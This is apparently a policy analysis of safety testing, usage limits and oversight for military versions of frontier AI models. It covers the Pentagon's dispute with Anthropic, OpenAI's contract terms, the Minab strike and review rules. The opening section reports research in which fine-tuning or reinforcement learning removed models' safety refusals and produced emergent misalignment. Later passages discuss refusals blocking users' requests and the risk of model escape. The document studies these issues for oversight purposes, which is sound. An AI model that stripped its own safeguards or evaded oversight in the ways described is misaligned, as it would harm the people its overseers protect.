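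The effect doesn't require a large model or extensive retraining. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, and also when the researchers trained a single, very small adapter and left a model's original weights unchanged.

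A Microsoft team studied refusals more directly in *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). They took models that already had safety training and trained each one further on a single request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model wrote several answers, another model scored how fully each one complied, and reinforcement learning rewarded the most compliant. In one open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test rose from 13 to 93 percent, with increases across many categories that the training had not covered. The result shows that training a model to accept one kind of request can make it accept others, although the team was trying to remove the safeguards, and a careful developer would train on a mixture of data that preserves some refusals.

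Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Before OpenAI released that model and a larger one, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking contests. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level, so the company released the weights. The experiment gives some support to the view that testing a parent model is enough, because even determined retraining didn't take the model past the High level. It also shows that OpenAI didn't take this for granted, and that testing a retrained copy is practical.

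In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples returned a misaligned model to normal behavior. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and on a classified network the developer may not be the one monitoring the model.

These experiments show that a good result for the parent is weak evidence about the copy's refusals in particular, which military customers most often ask companies to change. They don't show that government versions are unsafe, because none used a real military model or secret data, and most used harmful examples or set out to break safeguards. A company improving Claude's grasp of a foreign language would do neither.

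### Cleared users and isolated networks

Defenders of lighter testing can reply that a military model's users have passed background checks, that the military can log what they do, and that the public can't access the network. Fewer refusals also make some work safer. An analyst tracking a suspected weapons program needs a model that will discuss nerve agents, and a refusal during an attack could lead to deaths.

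Anthropic's own reasoning supports part of this. When it explained a 2025 policy change, the company wrote that its main concern about chemical and biological weapons at that level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft of the weights. Only a few thousand cleared officers would use the model on a classified network, so for this danger, a weaker filter there may well be a smaller risk than a strong one on a public website.

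Other dangers grow, since a cleared user can be a spy or can misuse the model on a superior's orders. For AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including a company's chief executive. It hasn't committed to meeting that standard on its own, and the recommendation concerns staff at AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to a general. A security clearance shows that the government trusts a person with its secrets, so it gives little protection if the government itself is misusing the model.

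Isolation makes it harder for a model to escape or for an outsider to reach it, but it also keeps the developer from seeing failures that it would catch within hours on a public service. Mistakes may also do more harm, because the output can influence a decision to use force. A sensible set of tests for a government version would therefore focus less on anonymous members of the public and more on insiders, errors in military tasks, and behavior when classified markings are present. The four published frameworks allow this adjustment, but none requires it.

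## Limits on government use and the Anthropic dispute

A company tests a model under its safety framework before supplying it, and its usage policy then governs what the customer may do with the model. Until recently, two of the Pentagon's four suppliers had usage policies that ruled out much military work. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Google barred the use of its AI for surveillance, or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, until it reversed the ban in 2025, as Biddle recounts.

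OpenAI's old ban on military use was easy to apply because a company can usually tell when its customer is a military. The newer rules depend on how the military uses the model, which a company can rarely see on a classified network.

Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions for customers it chose. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to them. By January 2026, the policy that the Pentagon's platform suppliers had agreed to also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained prohibited throughout. Anthropic's public usage policy alone was therefore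 a poor guide to what the military could do with Claude.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. Such a clause, which the Pentagon also calls "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's own policy forbids it.

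The memorandum also changed the Pentagon's definition of "responsible AI". According to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna et al., 2026), the term now means models free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers, with no usage limits beyond those in the law. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

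The demand for an "any lawful use" clause is separate from the demand about tuning. The clause removes a contractual ban but doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can sign it and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request. To meet the demand about tuning, the company may have to retrain the model.

The Pentagon also plans to require access to new models within 30 days of their public release. A company that fine-tunes a government version would have to finish the fine-tuning and any separate safety testing within those 30 days.

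### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute with Anthropic began before the memorandum. In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company that it must first drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two.

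Amodei was concerned that AI had made possible forms of mass surveillance of Americans that existing law was "not written to address". For example, the government can buy location records from commercial brokers, but it has never had enough analysts to use them to work out where millions of people sleep, worship and meet. A model could do that in an afternoon without anyone breaking a law. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

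Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mostly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. The term covers a system in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike, all without human involvement. This objection could lapse as models improve, whereas the objection to surveillance would become more serious.

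Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that military decisions should rest with people who answer to voters. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war and can tighten them, but nobody elects a software company. The Pentagon also argues that if every supplier adds its own limits, commanders must plan around several sets of private rules, any of which may change when a company issues a new policy.

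Vague limits add to the problem. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so a disagreement about what it covers might surface only during an operation. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception. A commander facing a swarm of drones would not have time to make that call.

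Even a contract with generous terms can't guarantee that a model will follow instructions. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. The majority on the federal appeals court in Washington that heard the case wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, Defense News reported. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

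Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about vague terms. The fear of a shutdown is a weaker argument against Anthropic's two clauses, because a contract clause can't stop a model from running and Anthropic couldn't access a model that the military had installed. Trained refusals could cause a failure, but OpenAI's models have those too. The appeal to existing law also doesn't address Anthropic's point that the law has fallen behind. Buyers normally respond to an unsuitable supplier by choosing another, which the Pentagon could have done without calling Anthropic a security risk.

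### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic publicly collapsed. It announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two sound like the terms the Pentagon had just rejected. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, found it perplexing that the Pentagon had accepted them from OpenAI.

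The contract's wording explains much of this. The main clause that OpenAI published lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements," and established safety and oversight protocols. The limits that follow mostly refer back to the law. Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause therefore makes the military's existing rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons, a promise to OpenAI, but it doesn't forbid anything those rules allow.

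The February clause on surveillance works in a similar way. It provides that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and adds "as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. Laperruque points out that they have rarely prevented large surveillance programs. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of the statutes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and bases its purchases of commercial data on the executive order. The word "unconstrained" also weakens the clause, since almost any program has some constraint.

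After a public backlash, OpenAI published stronger language on March 2. The new text bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information it has bought. This provision comes closest to what Anthropic had asked for. The government considers its data purchases legal, so a ban on using the purchased data to track Americans could forbid something the February text allowed.

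How much it forbids depends on a few words:

- **"Intentionally" and "deliberate".** Much surveillance of Americans is, in the government's terms, incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if one percent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking any of them.
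- **"Surveillance".** The government has long used this word for collecting data and not for searching data it already holds. On that reading, an analyst could ask the model to build profiles of Americans from an existing database. The words "tracking" and "monitoring" might prevent this, but OpenAI has published no definition of either.
- **"Lawful".** The executive branch decides what this means in the first instance, often in secret. It has never published its reasons for thinking that buying location data is compatible with a 2018 Supreme Court decision that the police need a warrant to track a phone, and no independent court has ruled on the question.

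The March terms also exclude military intelligence agencies such as the NSA, but Laperruque asks what happens when a joint task force includes NSA staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the department to run a task for it.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards are better than Anthropic's because they don't depend on a contract alone. It says that other developers have loosened their guardrails and "relied primarily on usage policies", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, while OpenAI runs its own filters and can check that nobody crosses the red lines. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, disagreed in a leaked memo to his staff, calling the arrangement "safety theater". Judging by the published text, OpenAI won one limit that may go further than the law, the March clause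 on purchased data, but its clause on weapons adds almost nothing.

### What is known about Google and xAI

The public knows far less about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The papers that Biddle described in September 2026 neither confirm nor rule this out, because they don't include Google's agreement for classified networks. The report is plausible, since it fits Semafor's account of loosened restrictions in Google's military models. If Google did agree to such a term, the Pentagon would have permission to use Gemini as it liked and could also ask Google to change how the model behaves.

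Google and xAI very probably both accepted an "all lawful uses" clause. Hegseth had ordered one for every AI contract, and the May announcement described the purpose of all the classified-network agreements as "lawful operational use". At a February meeting, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions about its contracts. One of them may have obtained limits like OpenAI's without publishing them, though it would have had good reason to mention them.

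### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24, 2026. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as indispensable.

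Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

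The formal decision followed on March 3. The next day, as Anthropic received the letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Federal law lets agencies exclude suppliers whose products could be used for sabotage or spying. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. Hegseth used two such laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

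| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems through global suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the agency may do | Keep a supplier out of national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
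| Which court heard the case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026 | The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, 2026 |

### The ruling in California

Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, relying largely on their own statements as evidence. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

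The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin didn't accept this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance and praised its work, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The government also undermined its own position by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed, since that concern would have applied even if Anthropic had signed the clause.

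She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from dealing with the company. The law required him to find that milder measures were not reasonably available, and the record did not show that he had considered any. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

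Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

The ruling in California left the second designation in force. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend it, weighing financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

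The majority relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

The California court had viewed similar evidence very differently. The refusals it discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The dispute over the operation involved a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and the record did not show whether it concerned ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the uncertainty and left the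 president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored regulating AI. On procedure, the majority found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

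The dispute over the 2018 law is about how it defines a supply chain risk. The law covers the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt or deny its use. On a broad reading, a developer that openly trains a model to refuse some tasks has manipulated its design to deny a function. A narrower reading interprets "manipulate" in light of the words around it and excludes published safety measures because they aren't like sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

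Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within that definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Her remarks at the May hearing indicate why she thought it did not. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If unpredictability is enough to justify the designation, the reasoning could apply to every company that sells the Pentagon a large language model.

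On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they are notable because full-court rehearings are rare.

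### The move away from Claude

In early March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended at the start of September. Shortly afterwards, with most of the work done, Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that he expected to finish by the end of the month. He also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it. That is a good reason to add suppliers, and it would have applied even if Anthropic had agreed to everything the Pentagon asked for.

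After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The 2018 law covers only work for the agency, but a large contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project. The designation could therefore have much the same effect as the wider ban Judge Lin struck down.

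Other parts of the government saw the danger differently. Weeks after the designation, Anthropic was giving agencies access to its new Mythos model and discussing further cooperation with senior White House officials.

### A developer's right to limit use

Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its model for every lawful purpose, and it did. The two courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company after it refuses. Neither held that a developer must allow every lawful use or that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits.

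Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may treat a company's refusal, together with doubts about how its model will behave, as a national-security risk, and may then exclude the company from both its own military contracts and other contractors' military work. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Under the California ruling, the government still can't punish a company for public criticism of the government or order the whole defense industry to boycott the company. The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, although their findings on free speech are hard to reconcile.

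No court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model without restrictions, or to retrain one, because the government never carried out its threat to use the Act. The courts also had no reason to decide whether limits that the Pentagon has agreed to in writing, such as OpenAI's, are enforceable. The D.C. Circuit treated restrictions trained into a model as part of the risk but did not decide which ones a military supplier may keep. For example, Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, and the Pentagon has not publicly objected.

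### Detecting and remedying a breach

A contract limit works as oversight only if someone can notice a breach and act on it. Once Claude was on a classified network, Anthropic could do neither, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or switch the model off.

OpenAI is better placed, if its filters work as it describes. They could catch a plainly forbidden request, but many breaches would depend on facts that are not in the request. An analyst might, for example, give the model 40,000 phone locations, identified only by number, and ask which phones spend the night at the same address. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phones belong to soldiers in a foreign army, but it may break the contract if they belong to people in Ohio, and the filter receives much the same text in both cases. OpenAI's engineers in military units might know whose phones they are, but it is unclear whether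 they could tell the company, and the "System Oversight" section that might settle this is redacted.

Anthropic's experience also gives suppliers a reason not to ask how the government uses their models. The Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic included a question that an executive had asked another company about an operation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the resulting uncertainty as evidence of risk. A supplier that suspects a breach now has to consider that it could lose the contract and much of its other defense business by asking about it.

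Even a company that is sure of a breach has poor remedies. It can end the agreement, which would cut off a model it runs in the cloud but not a copy the military has installed. It can sue for breach of contract, but courts can usually award only money, and a developer would struggle to put a dollar value on the misuse of its model. The government could also withhold the evidence as a state secret. The people with the most to lose, such as Americans whose movements the military had tracked, are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn of the misuse.

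The clauses still have some value. Military lawyers read contracts, and a cautious officer can cite a written ban when a superior asks for a questionable use, though the military is then enforcing the limit on itself.

### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The day before, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the phase-out had barely begun. According to Biddle, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used the company's models in the bombardment, including for "target identification".

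Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes a strike that press reports, citing US officials, blame on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. It is still unclear whether Claude had any part in the strike, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26. Palantir's Maven system helped select targets in the war and reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

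When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike, he said he did not know. His answer is the clearest public example of how little a developer may know about how its model is used, because the strike was one of the worst mistakes of the war.

Better information might not have revealed a breach of contract either. Anthropic's limit covered weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and Amodei has said that a human makes the final decision. If Claude suggested the school as a target from old data and an officer approved the strike, the military probably stayed within Anthropic's terms, even if the officer only glanced at the suggestion. Laperruque describes this danger as a human "in loop in name only", and cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it proposed. None of the limits that Anthropic fought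 for, or that OpenAI has published, sets a minimum standard for that review. Anthropic also cannot find out for itself what happened in Minab, so any answer will have to come from the Pentagon or from someone with the power to question it.

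## Review inside the military, the intelligence agencies and Congress

Several government bodies can ask the questions about Minab that Anthropic can't, including the Pentagon's testers, lawyers and inspector general, and the congressional committees that receive classified briefings. These bodies also do most of the review of a model's government version. The table lists the Pentagon's main reviews in roughly the order a model goes through them.

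| Review | Who does it | What it examines | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network authorization | Security officials, including DISA and the NSA | Whether the system protects data and resists attack | Barely |
| AI testing | The service or agency that wants the tool, with guidance from the CDAO | The finished system in its planned job | Only if the supplier shares the details |
| Operational testing | Military testers, overseen by an independent office | The finished system in realistic conditions | No |
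| Legal review | Military lawyers | A weapon and its intended use | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | The design, testing and planned use of an autonomous weapon | Indirectly, through the test evidence |

### Security checks, testing and legal review

To authorize a system for a network, an official reviews the security evidence and accepts the remaining risk in writing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires the security rules for national security systems to match or exceed those for other federal systems. These rules cover areas including encryption, logins and detecting intruders. A model could meet all of them and still invent a fact in an intelligence report. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude Gov model before use by prompting it, without examining how Anthropic trained it.

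The CDAO writes guidance on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The military services and defense agencies must put it into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). How closely anyone tests a model therefore depends partly on which service or agency wants it.

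GAO asked 10 services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said no requirements for their project matched the principles of Responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, and four had not identified any operational risks. GAO acknowledges that 10 projects are too few to describe the whole department. The survey also ended in August 2025, before most frontier models reached classified networks.

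Two individual answers bear directly on government versions of the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the government does much of its work with Claude Gov and its replacements.

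Operational testing comes later, when troops try a finished system in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the program that built the system, judges whether it works. The office concentrates on large weapon programs. The 2025 agreements, with ceilings of $200 million each, are small by that standard, so the office may never have looked at the models supplied under them. It has more reason to look at Maven, on which the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

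Pentagon policy also requires a legal review before the military acquires or modifies a weapon. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a lawful target. A chatbot that summarizes intelligence probably isn't a weapon under this policy, and a program that ranks targets for an officer is a borderline case. Even a thorough review would not have prevented a strike like the one on Minab if outdated intelligence caused it, because a lawful weapon can hit a school when the intelligence is wrong.

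### The autonomous-weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

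The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that has never appeared in the directive, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, as a Pentagon article republished by DoD ManTech explains. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

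CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous", but many uses of a frontier model do not require it. Cyber weapons are exempt, so the directive would not apply if Cyber Command used a model to break into an enemy's network without human direction. It also does not apply to a model that only advises an officer, even if the officer approves nearly everything it recommends.

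A harder case is a January 2026 contest in which the Pentagon offered $100 million for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. In one successful entry, according to Toh and Ayoub, the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. If the swarm can choose its own targets, the directive covers the whole weapon, including the model. If an operator chooses them, the weapon is semi-autonomous and normally does not need the senior review, although a mistranslated order could still send the drones to the wrong place.

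Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how hard it can be to tell whether drones are selecting their own targets. In its example, aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. The formation seems to count as a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one or whether doing so would count as selecting targets themselves. The directive's central standard of "appropriate" human judgment doesn't help much, because the United States told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard flexible.

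President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that this might not be enough time to study the risks. In a letter, he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that enemies might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating systems fielded in a hurry.

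It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No updated text appears to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 version of the directive, which may no longer be in force. The defense committees in Congress should know whether it has changed, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days of any change.

The Pentagon is setting up Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robots. A November 30 memo calls for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", including powers to buy equipment. A command that buys autonomous weapons and depends on them in combat would have good reason to want the senior review to be quick.

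### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a companion framework for the military and intelligence agencies. The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to take a human out of decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. It allowed other uses under conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

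A second group of uses counted as "high-impact". This category resembled the one in the budget office's rules for other agencies, but it also covered decisions that could seriously harm national security. The required precautions were similar too, and agencies had to list their high-impact uses in a yearly inventory for the White House. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing.

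None of this required a developer to report a training run. But NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body now called CAISI, the government's main contact for voluntary safety testing of frontier models.

Neither document is in force in December 2026. NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance" (full text in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The framework was formally still in force on the day of the Minab strike, so its rule on casualty estimates applied if the military used AI to make one.

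NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems by September 3. The policy had to include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's rules for other agencies. A classified annex was due the same day. The White House doesn't appear to have published the policy, and it is unclear whether officials finished it. The memorandum also told the Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI, due in early October, and its text gives CAISI no role.

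If a commercial product is unsuitable, the published text allows an agency to use one that a company or the agency's own staff have customized, or to develop its own. The agency should share the result with other agencies where possible. These provisions cover all four training cases in which someone changes or creates weights. A model that one agency retrained could end up in use at several others, and nothing in the text requires anyone to tell the original developer.

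The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's fear about Anthropic, but it could also restrict OpenAI, which says it can update the filters around its classified models. If an update that blocks more requests counts as a material modification, OpenAI would need permission to tighten its own safeguards. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The agencies report any exceptions to two White House advisers, not to Congress.

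The administration says it made the change because the Biden memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, says the new text tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so. By contrast, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the administration's June directives as a turn toward caution. NSPM-11 does require testing and reliable, controllable systems, but its published text forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", while the framework had named particular uses that an agency lawyer could check a project against.

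The intelligence agencies follow NSPM-11 too, including the secret annex. It requires agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with it, so the ethical principles for AI that the Director of National Intelligence's office published in 2020 may have changed. The agencies also follow older rules that apply whatever technology they use, such as the surveillance statutes and the procedures under Executive Order 12333, which limit how they collect, keep and share information about Americans. An analyst who asks a model about an American must therefore follow rules about the data, but the public rules don't cover whether the agency may fine-tune a model on that data, or who must approve it.

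### The defense acts and other bills

The defense authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, comes closest to requiring a review of the models themselves. It orders a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses, and sets a January 2028 deadline for assessing the major ones. Companies replace their models every few months, so most of those now on Maven will probably be gone by then.

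The act also calls for security standards for the Pentagon's AI suppliers to prevent theft of models and tampering with training data. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the senior review under Directive 3000.09. An earlier act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The act also created a steering committee on the most advanced future AI and requires it to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, worries that such a committee could lose momentum and suggests that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress would help. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, with an emphasis on competition with China.

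These provisions require assessments, standards and reports, but none forbids a use of AI or settles whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model. It is unclear what the 2027 act will add. Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress some leverage, since a new combatant command needs a statute, and the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31. But according to the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes.

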